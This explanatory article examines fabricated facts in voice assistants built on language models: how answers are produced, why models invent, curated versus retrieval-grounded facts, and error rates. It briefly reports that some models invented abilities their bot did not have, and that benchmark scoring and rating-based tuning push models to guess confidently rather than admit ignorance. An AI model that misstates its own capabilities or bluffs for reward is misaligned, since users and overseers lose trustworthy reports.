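# Fabricated facts in voice assistants built on language models: how often they occur, how they are caught, and what they do to trust

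## How a voice assistant comes to state a fact, and where invention enters

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken requests aloud, usually through a smart speaker, a phone or a car. Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and for about a decade Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant relied mostly on commands and answers that engineers had prepared. In 2025 and 2026 all three companies rebuilt their assistants on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. OpenAI instead added voice to ChatGPT, which had been an LLM product from the start.

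An LLM can answer questions that nobody prepared for, but it can also give a precise, fluent answer that is false. A company can deal with this in roughly three ways: check every fact before the assistant speaks it, make the model write from sources found by a search, or accept some errors and manage them. To choose among these, the company needs to know where in the system a false sentence can arise.

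### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks a smart speaker how tall the Eiffel Tower is. The speaker runs a small program that listens only for the wake word ("Alexa", "Hey Google"). Once it detects the word, the speaker records what follows and normally sends the recording to the company's servers. Speech recognition then turns the recording into text. It sometimes gets the words wrong, and the assistant may then give an accurate answer to a question the person didn't ask.

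Software next identifies the type of request (a timer, a song, a light switch, a question) and routes it to the system that should handle it. In Alexa+, the LLM-based Alexa announced in 2025, the router also picks the model. Amazon said at the launch that customers expect Alexa to be fast, that there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and that its router therefore matches each request to the model that suits it best. According to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, Alexa+ handles tasks such as booking a repair with "experts", Amazon's name for bundles of systems, instructions and programming interfaces.

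The height can come from four places. An employee may have written or approved the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall", which makes it a curated entry. A database may hold a record for the tower with a field for height, and a template turns the number into a sentence. A search may find a web page, from which the assistant reads an extract or an LLM composes an answer. Or the assistant looks nothing up, and the LLM produces the height from what engineers loosely call its memory, the numerical weights set during training. These weights make some continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is" likelier than others, but they contain no page about the tower that anyone could open and check.

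Finally, a speech synthesiser reads the text aloud, in the same voice whether the answer came from a checked record or the model made it up. Some systems merge several of these steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could take in and produce audio within a single model, which leaves no written answer for another program to inspect unless engineers arrange for one.

A voice assistant can invent facts when an LLM composes the wording of its answer. This can happen even when the LLM is working from a good web page, because it still writes a new sentence and can add to the page's content or garble it.

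### Stored answers and composed answers

The older assistants had little room to invent facts because they read out a stored sentence, a database field or an extract from a web page. They still made plenty of mistakes when an entry was out of date, a web page was wrong, or the software matched the question to the wrong entry. But a person had written each false sentence, and an engineer could find and fix it. When nothing matched, the assistant apologised and said it did not know. People got used to asking for little. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* reports that Alexa is on more than 600 million devices, whose owners used it for timers, sports scores and music far more than for shopping.

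The rebuilt assistants compose their answers, a risk Amazon acknowledged when it launched Alexa+. It wrote that LLMs often give different answers to the same question and sometimes hallucinate, which it considered tolerable in some chats but not for controlling a home or reporting the news. Amazon therefore built systems to tie answers to sources and signed up the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and more than 200 other outlets. Apple (2026) described a similar design for Siri AI, the version of Siri it announced in June 2026, which generates answers from current information on the web, for instance about when and where to see the next solar eclipse. Neither company said which questions trigger a search and which the model answers from memory, information a listener would need to judge how far to trust a given sentence.

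To cut costs, Amazon is moving Alexa+ partly back toward fixed responses. Business Insider obtained internal Amazon documents from late 2025 and early 2026. According to TechNews' summary of them, *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), Amazon was reducing unnecessary computation through caching (keeping a result for reuse) and more "deterministic" responses. Fixed responses are easier to check than newly generated ones, but caching doesn't itself involve any checking, so if a cache holds an invented answer, everyone who asks that question will hear it.

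### Which models run which assistants

Of the four main products, Alexa+ is the one where it is hardest to tell which model produces an answer. At launch, its router chose among models that included Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Within days, CNBC reported that Claude was handling most questions, and Amazon called this false. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*, Amazon said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) reported that Claude was still answering some queries in December 2025.

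Amazon has since been moving Alexa+ toward its own models, according to TechNews's account of the documents, and those models have also been changing. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Amazon was retiring most of its flagship Nova models, though a spokesperson promised continued support for the ones customers rely on (*Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat). The shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, relied on Claude as of June, and The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) described Amazon looking at OpenAI's models as one possible replacement. Amazon released its newest model, Ergo, on December 1, but pitched it for software engineering and office agents, not speakers (Amazon, 2026). As of late 2026, Alexa+ is best described as running on a shifting mix of Amazon's models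 and Claude, in proportions that have not been published. An error rate measured on Alexa+ may therefore not apply a few months later, because the mix of models may have changed.

It is unclear how much of Siri AI is Google's. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple presented five models, some running on the device and some on servers, which it described as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", as quoted in MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Amar Subramanya, who leads Apple's AI work, said that Apple had trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from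 Gemini models. That is a narrower role for Google than the January statement suggested. Apple said the fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* goes further, reporting that Siri AI runs on a custom Gemini model of about 1.2 trillion parameters, licensed for roughly $1 billion a year. Apple's account is more detailed, but under either account, testing Google's Gemini is not the same as testing Siri. Siri AI is also very new. Apple released its yearly software updates on September 14, 2026, and extended Siri AI to more languages on October 26.

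Gemini for Home, the successor to Google Assistant on smart speakers, runs on Google's Gemini models. Google finished rolling it out around the start of 2026, at about the time Amazon opened Alexa+ to all owners of compatible speakers. The reviewer in Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* had used Gemini for Home for a couple of months and found it much slower than its predecessor and not reliably more accurate. ChatGPT Voice runs on OpenAI's models. Users can tell the model family from both brand names, but not the version. A company may well use a smaller, faster model for voice than for text chat, so scores from text tests are only a rough guide to how accurate the voice assistant is.

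### False, unsupported, or both

Researchers call false or unsupported model output "hallucination". The word covers several things, which the narrower terms below distinguish. The spoken examples are illustrations, not recordings.

| Term | Meaning | Spoken example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | A specific claim, stated as true, that the model invented and that is false or has no support in any source | "Gustave Eiffel spent his seventieth birthday stuck in one of the tower's lifts." |
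| Misstated fact | A claim about something real with a detail wrong | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." (It opened in 1889.) |
| Unverified output | Generated text that reaches the user without any person, source or program having checked its claims | "Painters recoat the tower about every seven years." (True, but here the model produced it from memory and nothing checked it.) |
| Grounding | Making the model write from supplied source text or records instead of from memory | "The tower's official website gives its height as 330 metres." (The model had the page and wrote from it.) |
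| Abstention | Declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known | "I don't know how many people took the stairs yesterday." |

The line between fabricating and misstating is blurry. A made-up birthday for a real person is both an invention and a wrong detail about something real. The wording in the grounding example doesn't prove that an answer is grounded either, since a model can produce the words "the official website gives" without consulting any website. Whether an answer is grounded depends on how the system produced it, which a listener cannot tell from hearing the answer.

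Being false and being unsupported by the source are separate faults. If the assistant retrieves a page that gives only the tower's height, and the model adds the sentence about the painters, the addition is true but unsupported by the source. If the page dates from 2021, it gives the height as 324 metres, which was right until a new antenna raised the tower to 330 in 2022. An assistant that repeats the old number gives a false answer that matches its source. A checker that compares answers with their sources will flag the sentence about the painters and pass the outdated height.

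The theoretical literature is divided in the same way. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, in which a fact is anything the source documents can contain. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true. Results of this kind are therefore about unsupported output and don't count falsehoods.

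### Why models invent

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a small trial in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, without web search. Each chatbot gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

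Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, they prove, the resulting "base model" would make errors. The proof goes through an easier task: given a sentence, label it valid or invalid. Anyone can turn a language model into such a labeller by calling a sentence valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above a set threshold. If the labeller does badly on an even mix of true sentences and random errors, the model must also generate errors:

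error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of generated outputs that are wrong, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is very small because each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities, taken together at that threshold, differ from those of the text it learned from. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero.

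A model's errors therefore depend on what a labeller can learn. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can only learn them one by one. It sees Einstein's birthday many times in training and gets it right. If someone's birthday never appeared in training, the model can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones, and if it appeared only once, in an obituary for example, the model has very little to go on. To estimate how many facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, who found that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good guide to how much the sample has missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

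The full theorem subtracts corrections that are small when the training set is large. With 100 million training examples they come to about two percentage points, so the floor for a well-calibrated model is roughly 18%. The theorem also shows that a well-calibrated model need not do much worse than 20%, so the bound is close to tight, at least in this idealised setting of facts with no pattern behind them.

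This suggests that a voice assistant can fairly safely give the height of a famous tower from memory, but not obscure trivia. That is a problem for any assistant that volunteers surprising facts, since a fact is often surprising because few people have written it down.

Rare facts cause some errors, and others come from a model that is poor at the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Long reasoning is too slow for spoken conversation, and Amazon's engineers have described switching it off in Alexa+. Models also repeat errors from their training text.

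Invention is still not inevitable in a finished product, as Kalai and colleagues state explicitly. Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. It would resemble the Alexa of 2015. The theorem covers base models, and companies train their models further before release, partly to reduce false answers.

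Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the failure of further training to teach models to say "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of a thousand questions, guessing every time earns about 300 points and produces about 700 false statements, while abstaining every time earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to score well on these benchmarks are therefore tuning them to guess. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains an invention. They propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers, so that a model scores better by answering only when its confidence is above a given level.

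This half of the paper is less secure than the first, which proves a minimum error rate for base models. The claim about tests is an argument from incentives, supported by a count of scoring rules, and the paper does not measure how much of the guessing in any released product comes from the pursuit of benchmark scores. A company that makes a voice assistant is also free to reward abstention in its own training, if it is willing to let the assistant say "I don't know" more often. Searching the web first does not remove the problem, because when the search finds nothing useful, the model must still guess or admit that it does not know.

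## The case for checking every fact before it is spoken

The surest way to keep a model from inventing facts is to have people write them instead. In this approach, called offline curation, people find facts, check and reword them, and store them in a list before any conversation begins. The assistant then reads one out when it fits the conversation.

Checking every fact before it is spoken works better for facts that an assistant volunteers than for answers to questions. The company picks the subject and can hold a fact back until someone has checked it, and users won't notice the facts it leaves out. Volunteered facts are also often the rare ones that a model working from memory is most likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on a trade-off between accuracy and variety. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text either produces some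 invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. A trivia feature needs variety because people tire of hearing the same few facts.

The best evidence for this view comes from two teams that tested fun facts on Alexa users before Alexa+ existed. Both worked on bots for the Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge, an Amazon contest in which university teams built assistants that talk people through recipes and do-it-yourself (DIY) jobs. One team was from Amazon and ran an internal bot alongside the contest, and the other was from NOVA University in Lisbon. Both also tried having a language model write the facts, but decided not to let users hear them unchecked.

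### How offline curation works

Vedula, Castellucci and colleagues at Amazon (2024) collected 1,379 cooking facts from websites such as facts.net for *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces*. A typical one is that the US president traditionally pardons a turkey at Thanksgiving. They trained a classifier to pick facts that were both interesting and relevant to the recipe. It reached an F1 score of 82%, which combines how many of its picks are right with how many of the good facts it finds. The classifier does not check whether a fact is true, so an invented fact about a kitchen tool could pass as relevant and interesting. The truth of what users hear therefore depends on the people who prepare the list.

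For *The Wizard of Curiosities* (2023), Vicente, Ferreira and colleagues in Lisbon collected 1,351 facts by hand, 754 about cooking and 597 about DIY. They searched Google for a broad subject such as fruit, then for narrower ones such as avocados. They kept the facts to about 15 words on average so that listeners could follow them. The bot had more than 100,000 recipes and DIY articles, too many to match with facts by hand, so for each task, software compared the meaning of the task's text with the meaning of each fact and kept the three best matches.

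To avoid getting in the way, their bot also asked users at the end of a step whether they wanted to hear a fun fact, and told one only if they said yes. It never asked at the start of a task or during very long steps, left several steps between offers, and stopped asking after a refusal.

This process never writes a new claim while the user waits. As with the older assistants' stored answers, correcting a wrong entry once fixes it for every user. A model that composes each fact afresh has no entry to correct, so it may repeat the same mistake in different words.

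Still, curated facts have not necessarily been verified. *Advancing conversational task assistance*, Amazon's report on the second year of the contest, by Agichtein, Johnston and colleagues, describes people editing the cooking facts for grammar, style, relevance, interest and appropriateness, but does not list accuracy. Vicente and colleagues likewise describe editing for quality and suitability, and give no error rate for their own collection. Trivia websites are not careful publications, and this kind of editing does not correct a false story copied from one of them. A company that wanted to check every fact before it was spoken would have to trace each one to a better source than the page where someone found it.

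### What the models produced

To test whether a model could write the facts, Vedula and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generate 50 of them. They judged eight (16%) to be false or without evidence, including one about a Can Opener Museum that the model had made up. The 16% figure does not separate false claims from unsupported ones, and because the sample was small, it is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

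GPT-3.5 has also long been superseded. It belongs to the generation of models that ChatGPT launched with in 2022, and *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide for software developers, lists its main version among the models that OpenAI was retiring this year. The 16% figure therefore doesn't show how often current assistants make errors.

Vicente and colleagues found that generated facts were often false, and concluded that this ruled them out for a bot that guides people through practical work. They reported no count and did not name the model they tried. In their one example, the model explained that microwaves heat food by making its water molecules vibrate, which is roughly right, but added that this vibration is "good for your body" because it makes the cells produce more energy. Nothing in the delivery would help a listener tell that the second claim was invented, and that claim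 is health advice that someone may hear while using a microwave.

Some rival teams were just as wary. According to Agichtein and colleagues, Purdue University's team deliberately avoided using language models for factual answers. It used them to work out what a user wanted, to interpret searches and to make small talk. Other teams relied on what their models had absorbed in training. To Agichtein and colleagues, structured records seemed to give more accurate answers than this approach, with fewer hallucinations, such as steps for preparing ingredients that do not exist. This was their impression from the contest, and they give no measurement to support it.

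Vedula and colleagues chose to correct facts offline, and no user in their live test heard a generated fact. Under their approach, a model could still write first drafts. But a person would have to check all 50 drafts to find the eight bad ones, so the model would only save the work of writing them.

### What a checked fact is worth

In Amazon's live test, users reacted well to 66% of the facts. Conversations with facts were rated 40% higher than those without and ran 37% longer. Vedula and colleagues compared 150 conversations that included facts with 300 that did not, over a period they give as six weeks. Agichtein and colleagues report the same three results and count 1,373 facts, but they date the test from 24 December 2022 to 17 January 2023, which is less than four weeks.

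The 40% gain in ratings is hard to take at face value. Ratings ran from one to five, so a 40% gain was possible only if the conversations without facts averaged less than 3.6. A few months later, Amazon gave the same bot a better way to search for recipes, and its average rating rose about 20%, from 3.16 to 3.78. If the 40% is right, fun facts raised ratings twice as much as better recipe search did. The gain in conversation length is easier to believe but means less, because telling a fact and then asking the user whether it was interesting takes time.

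The Lisbon test was larger, and Vicente and colleagues published enough detail for others to reanalyze the result. They randomly assigned users to a version of the bot that offered facts or one that did not, ran the test for six months, and kept the 1,036 rated conversations of at least three turns.

| Group | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offered facts and accepted at least one | 526 | 3.94 |
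| Offered facts, but refused or ignored them | 211 | 3.55 |
| Everyone offered facts | 737 | 3.83 |
| Facts switched off | 299 | 3.62 |

The third row is a weighted average of the first two. Vicente and colleagues report a headline gain of 9.7%. That figure seems to come from comparing the average rating of people who accepted a fact (3.94) with that of everyone who heard none (3.59), either because they declined the offer or because their version of the bot had no facts to offer. But people chose whether to accept, and as Vicente and colleagues acknowledge, someone enjoying the conversation is more likely both to accept a fun fact and to give a high rating.

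Random assignment allows a fair comparison only between everyone offered facts and everyone whose bot had none. Their averages were 3.83 and 3.62, a gain of 0.21 points, or just under 6%. If the offer made no difference to those who refused it, those who accepted gained an average of about 0.29 points.

Even the 6% gain is uncertain. Ratings in this contest varied widely. Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2023), in *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features*, found a standard deviation of 1.55 points in 1,681 conversations with the Lisbon bot. With that spread, a difference of 0.21 between groups of this size is about two standard errors, so the true gain could plausibly be from roughly zero to 0.4 points. They also report that only about 10% of users left a rating. A fun fact probably pleases people a little, but the evidence is too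 weak to promise more. The test also provides little evidence about the effect of hearing many facts, since only 47 of the 737 conversations contained more than one.

### How often a listener would hear a false one

The argument for checking is that leaving out a doubtful fact does little harm, while including it could do more. When someone asks an assistant for help with dinner, any fun fact the assistant adds is an extra. If the assistant leaves it out, the user loses a small pleasure without knowing it. If the fact is false and the user notices, they may also start to doubt the oven temperature the assistant gave them. If they don't notice, they may believe something untrue about how microwaves affect their health.

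Even an assistant with a low error rate can still expose a regular user to false facts, because small risks add up. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's facts are false and that a user hears five facts a day. Over 30 days, the user hears 150 facts, of which three on average are false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 150 facts are true is 0.98^150, or just under 5%, so the user has about a 95% chance of hearing at least one false fact in that time.

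| Share of facts that are false | False facts per month, on average | Chance of hearing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 2% | 3 | 95% |
| 16% | 24 | Over 99.9% |

If a voice assistant tells each user five facts a day, no more than about one fact in 2,900 could be false to keep a user's chance of hearing a false one within 30 days below 5%. With a million users and an error rate of 2%, the assistant would speak 100,000 false facts every day.

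The 2% error rate is an illustrative assumption, and five facts a day is heavy use. At one fact a day, the chance of hearing a false one within the month falls to 45%. The average of three false facts holds whether or not errors are independent, but the 95% figure assumes they are. Errors probably cluster, because a model that is weak on the history of kitchen tools will make repeated errors about them. Some users would then hear many false facts and others none. The same calculation applies to a curated list. If 2% of Amazon's 1,379 facts were false, users would hear those 28 or so entries just as often until someone corrected them.

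Whether three false facts a month is too many depends on how much harm each one does. At a 2% error rate, a user hears 49 true facts for every false one, so unchecked facts do more good than harm unless one false fact does more harm than 49 true ones do good. At GPT-3.5's 16% error rate, that threshold falls to about five true facts. Bad health advice, or a mistake that makes a cook stop trusting the instructions, is much more likely to outweigh 49 true facts than a wrong date in a story about turkeys.

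Neither team measured that harm. Every fact their users heard came from a curated list, so the two tests show the benefit of such facts but not the effect of false ones. Both teams assumed that a false aside damages the main task. That is plausible, and it is a sensible worry for a bot that people follow while handling hot pans.

### Where hand checking runs out

The obvious objection to checking every fact is the amount of work. Vedula and colleagues themselves concede that correcting facts offline "may not scale". The Lisbon team moved to generated facts for the next year's contest, and its paper *TWIZ-v2* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2023) calls manual curation a bottleneck.

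The size of the bottleneck depends on what the company wants. If checking a fact takes ten minutes, which is a guess, one person could check a list the size of Amazon's in about six working weeks. But that list covers only cooking, and the Lisbon collection had about one fact for every 74 tasks, so the assistant had to reuse the same facts across many recipes. Giving each of 100,000 tasks its own three facts would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year. Amazon could afford that, but a university team could not. Some facts also go out of date, as the Eiffel Tower's height did in 2022, so part of the work would never end.

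A company can decide in advance which facts its assistant volunteers, but it can't list everything users will ask, however much it spends. *GRILLBot In Practice* (Fischer, Mackie and colleagues, 2024) reports that ratings of a rival bot in the contest, built at the University of Glasgow, rose by 13% after it began using a larger language model to answer questions and handle unexpected requests live. In conversations that included a question, ratings rose by 30%. The study compared ratings before and after the change, without random assignment, so other improvements to the bot may explain part of the gain. Even so, the gain is at least as large as any the Lisbon team can show for its curated facts.

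Live answers also made users wait for the model, which stored facts do not. The average time to answer a question rose from 0.89 to 1.66 seconds. The team cut the model off after two seconds, and 19% of question-answering attempts hit that limit, so the bot gave a stock reply instead.

The Glasgow bot also made mistakes. The team reviewed 25 conversations in which users had asked it to swap an ingredient and accepted its suggestion. They judged that 73% of the replacements would work, 18% were unusual and 9% were wrong. Fischer and colleagues also report that their models invented abilities the bot did not have, proposed unrealistic tasks and sometimes produced potentially dangerous replies. The models were from 2023 and small by today's standards.

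The Glasgow team checked its model's output by hand where it could. According to Agichtein and colleagues, it had a model write activities for the major American holidays, and people reviewed them for consistency and quality before users saw them. This was possible because the team knew the holiday dates in advance, but it could not foresee that someone halfway through a recipe would have no eggs. For a request like that, an assistant that speaks only checked sentences has to say that it doesn't know, unless a program can check the answer in the second or two before the assistant speaks.

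## The case for generating answers from retrieved sources

A company that can't check every sentence in advance can still control what the model reads before it writes. The argument for doing so is that a model may word its answers freely as long as it takes their content from trusted material, such as an encyclopedia, a catalogue or a newspaper's archive. People vet a source once, and the assistant can then use it to answer thousands of questions nobody foresaw. How well this works depends on how closely the model keeps to its sources and whether the search finds the right ones.

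### How retrieval and grounding work

Engineers call the usual design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the chosen documents into passages and indexes them, often in two ways. A lexical index lists the words in each passage. A semantic index stores an embedding of each passage, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

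Suppose someone who has just heard the height of the Eiffel Tower asks, "And how long did it take to build?" The system first rewrites the question to include the tower's name, then runs a lexical search and a semantic search. The lexical search finds passages that share words with the question. The semantic search can also find a passage that gives the dates of construction, January 1887 to March 1889, without using the word "build". The system merges the results and puts the best few passages in the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model then writes something like "A little over two years."

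Grounding works because the supplied text changes which continuations are likely. With the dates in its prompt, the model only has to copy or subtract them, which is much easier than recalling them. The benefit should be greatest for rare facts, where Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts the most errors from memory. But the instruction to use the passages is also only text in the prompt, so it makes the model less likely to add claims that aren't in them but doesn't rule this out. If a passage is false, the model will probably repeat it.

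### Fun facts written from Wikipedia

For TWIZ-v2, the Lisbon team's 2023 bot, Ferreira and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the title of the user's task, the current step and a relevant Wikipedia passage, and had it write a fun fact. Annotators compared these facts with the team's hand-curated ones, scoring each from 0 to 2 on three qualities and picking a winner. The team collected 150 annotations, three for each of 50 pairs.

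| Source of the fact | Chosen as better | Relevance to the step | Truthfulness | Fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated by hand | Not given | 0.71 | 1.78 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 with a Wikipedia passage | 66.67% | 1.56 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

The annotators rated the generated facts less truthful but still preferred them, most likely because the facts were more relevant. The curated collection was too small to have a fact for every recipe, let alone every step, while GPT-4 could write about whatever the cook was doing. The annotators found neither kind of fact much fun.

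An average truthfulness score of 1.50 is hard to turn into an error rate. If annotators gave only zeros and twos, a quarter of the generated facts failed outright, compared with 11% of the curated ones. If they gave only ones and twos, half of the generated facts had some flaw, compared with 22% of the curated ones. The average for generated facts fell short of a perfect score by more than twice as much as the average for curated facts. Annotators judged truthfulness "according to the provided information", so they may have given low marks to some facts that were true but absent from the passage.

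GPT-4 is three years old, and a current model would probably keep closer to the passage it is given. The annotators' preference is the more lasting result. If people prefer a relevant claim to a true one, a company that tunes its assistant on user ratings could make it less accurate without noticing.

The same team also had models write short descriptions to make recipes sound appealing. In a check of 100 recipes, 29% of the descriptions by Vicuna-7B, a small open model, mentioned an ingredient that the recipe didn't contain. The figure was 57% for an even smaller model that the team had trained for the task. Ferreira and colleagues found almost all of these invented ingredients easy to identify, so software could remove them automatically by comparing each description with the recipe's complete ingredient list. There is no similar list for checking a fun fact about avocados.

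### Film titles from a catalogue

Amazon's video search for Alexa+ uses such a complete list. Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam (2026), in *From Demo to Production*, describe how they built it for Fire TV, Amazon's television system, and the Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen. The language model rewords the viewer's request and ranks titles that a search has already pulled from the Fire TV catalogue. An invented film can't appear in the results because the model only chooses among existing entries and never writes a title itself.

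Mehta and colleagues treat 300 to 500 milliseconds as the limit for a response that feels prompt, but an LLM can take several seconds. Their design therefore uses small specialised models to read each request first and label its parts as a title, person or genre. These models were roughly 20% more accurate at labelling than a much larger general LLM. They were also more consistent, giving the same labels to repeated or reworded requests 99.5% of the time, against 94.6% for the general model, which sometimes mislabelled "Marvel" as a film title.

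Two searches then run in parallel. The fast one matches the labels against fields in the catalogue, while a fallback compares meanings using embeddings. If the fast search returns a confident result, the viewer gets that. If it doesn't, the fallback's results are ready without extra wait. The system uses an LLM, which is slower, only for requests that need it, and the LLM starts from the fallback's results. When the LLM is overloaded, the viewer gets those results as they are. Simple requests take 200 to 300 milliseconds, at a tiny fraction of the LLM's cost.

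A reason to run the fallback every time is that the system can't always tell which requests are hard. "New Dean Potter documentary" looks like a simple lookup of a person, a genre and a date, but Potter is the film's subject, not a cast member, and the catalogue has no field for subjects.

Mehta and colleagues scored the results with nDCG@5, which rates the first five titles from 0 to 1. The measure divides each title's relevance by log₂(position + 1), adds these up, and divides the total by that of the best possible order. If only one title is right, the score is 1 when that title is first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.5 when it is third.

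| Type of request | Baseline built for speed | With fallback | Standard the team set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-sensitive, such as age limits | 0.60 | 0.90 | Zero tolerance |
| Words distorted by speech recognition | 0.50 | 0.71 | Near-perfect |
| Title the viewer remembered wrongly | 0.58 | 0.65 | Near-perfect |
| Simple attribute, such as a genre | 0.83 | 0.83 | Near-perfect |
| Reasoning about tone or plot | 0.53 | 0.53 | Tolerant |

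Safety-sensitive requests gained the most, followed by requests that speech recognition had garbled, for example when the microphone cut off after "Catch me if you". The team reports an overall rise from 0.51 to 0.70 for requests that look easy but aren't. If that group consists of the distorted and misremembered titles, these figures imply that about seven in eight were distorted, so the overall gain mostly reflects better handling of misheard speech.

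Several scores remain well below the team's own standards. The test sets deliberately contain many hard cases, so the system probably scores higher on everyday requests. The fallback didn't improve results for requests that call for reasoning, and complex requests have grown from under 1% of Fire TV traffic two years ago to nearly 6%. For safety, the system removes unsuitable titles before the model ranks anything, so the model can't override a parental setting. The score of 0.90 measures ranking quality, not how many unsuitable titles got through.

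An LLM did the scoring, so the team checked its scores against those of three experts on 281 queries, each graded on a three-point scale. Agreement between the LLM and each expert, corrected for chance, was 0.95, 0.88 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.88. The LLM was therefore about as reliable as another expert at judging whether a film fits a request, but that is a different task from judging whether a sentence about the film is true.

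Mehta and colleagues also warn that on a voice device "a rare failure costs the modality, not one query", meaning that a single slow or unheard reply can lead people to stop using voice altogether. The warning is plausible, coming from engineers who run the product, and is a reason to keep the fallback ready. But they give no figures on how many people stop, and they were writing about delays, not false facts.

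The design covers only video search, where every right answer to a request for a film is an entry in one catalogue. The same approach could work for sports scores, shop opening hours or songs, where the model can pick a record and leave the wording to a template. It doesn't extend to general-knowledge questions such as why the Eiffel Tower was unpopular in 1887, because no list holds all the acceptable answers and the model has to write its own.

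### Buying access to the news

Amazon has paid for sources to use in answering questions about current events. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Amazon was approaching publishers before the launch of Alexa+, when the old Alexa could not answer questions about breaking news very precisely. Wrong answers to test questions also delayed the release of Alexa+, according to a Washington Post report cited by Fortune (2025).

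The best-documented agreement is between Amazon and The New York Times. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reported that the deal lets Amazon use summaries and short excerpts from the newspaper, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, to answer questions in products such as Alexa. TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year.

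The deal also lets Amazon train its models on the newspaper's articles, which improves accuracy much less than retrieval does. A model can copy from an article retrieved into its prompt, but training on the article only adjusts the model's weights, and the model may later get its contents wrong, as with any other training text. A licence therefore allows Amazon to ground answers in a publisher's work but doesn't show that it does. Digiday found the Times' announcement vague about whether its content would power Alexa+, and noted that Amazon kept its talks with publishers secret.

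Amazon is more specific about the sources for some Alexa+ features than for others. Its help page *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?* states that personal news briefings draw on articles licensed from its news partners. Alexa Podcasts, a feature from May 2026 that produces an audio episode on almost any topic, draws on more than 200 news publications and what Amazon calls "a wide range of sources", which it does not list. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Amazon's Daniel Rausch said that the models gather facts in general through "information experts". This suggests that Alexa+ looks up more than news, but doesn't show how often.

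Licensed text has been checked by professional editors, arrives quickly, and lets an engineer compare a wrong answer with the source article. Listeners have a harder time making that comparison. According to MediaPost's *Conde Nast And Other Publishers To Leverage Amazon's New Alexa+*, Alexa+ can summarise Condé Nast's articles and link to the originals, but a link is little use to someone listening to a speaker with no screen.

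### Where grounding still fails

A search can return a passage on the right subject that lacks the fact needed. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists this among the main reasons why models still hallucinate when they use retrieval. Given three pages about the Eiffel Tower's construction, none of which mentions its cost, a model may still invent a figure. The pages may make that figure more convincing, since everything around it is accurate. Models can also overlook a relevant passage in the middle of a long prompt. When a system searches several times before answering, it can base one search on a fact it invented in an earlier step, and the error then spreads.

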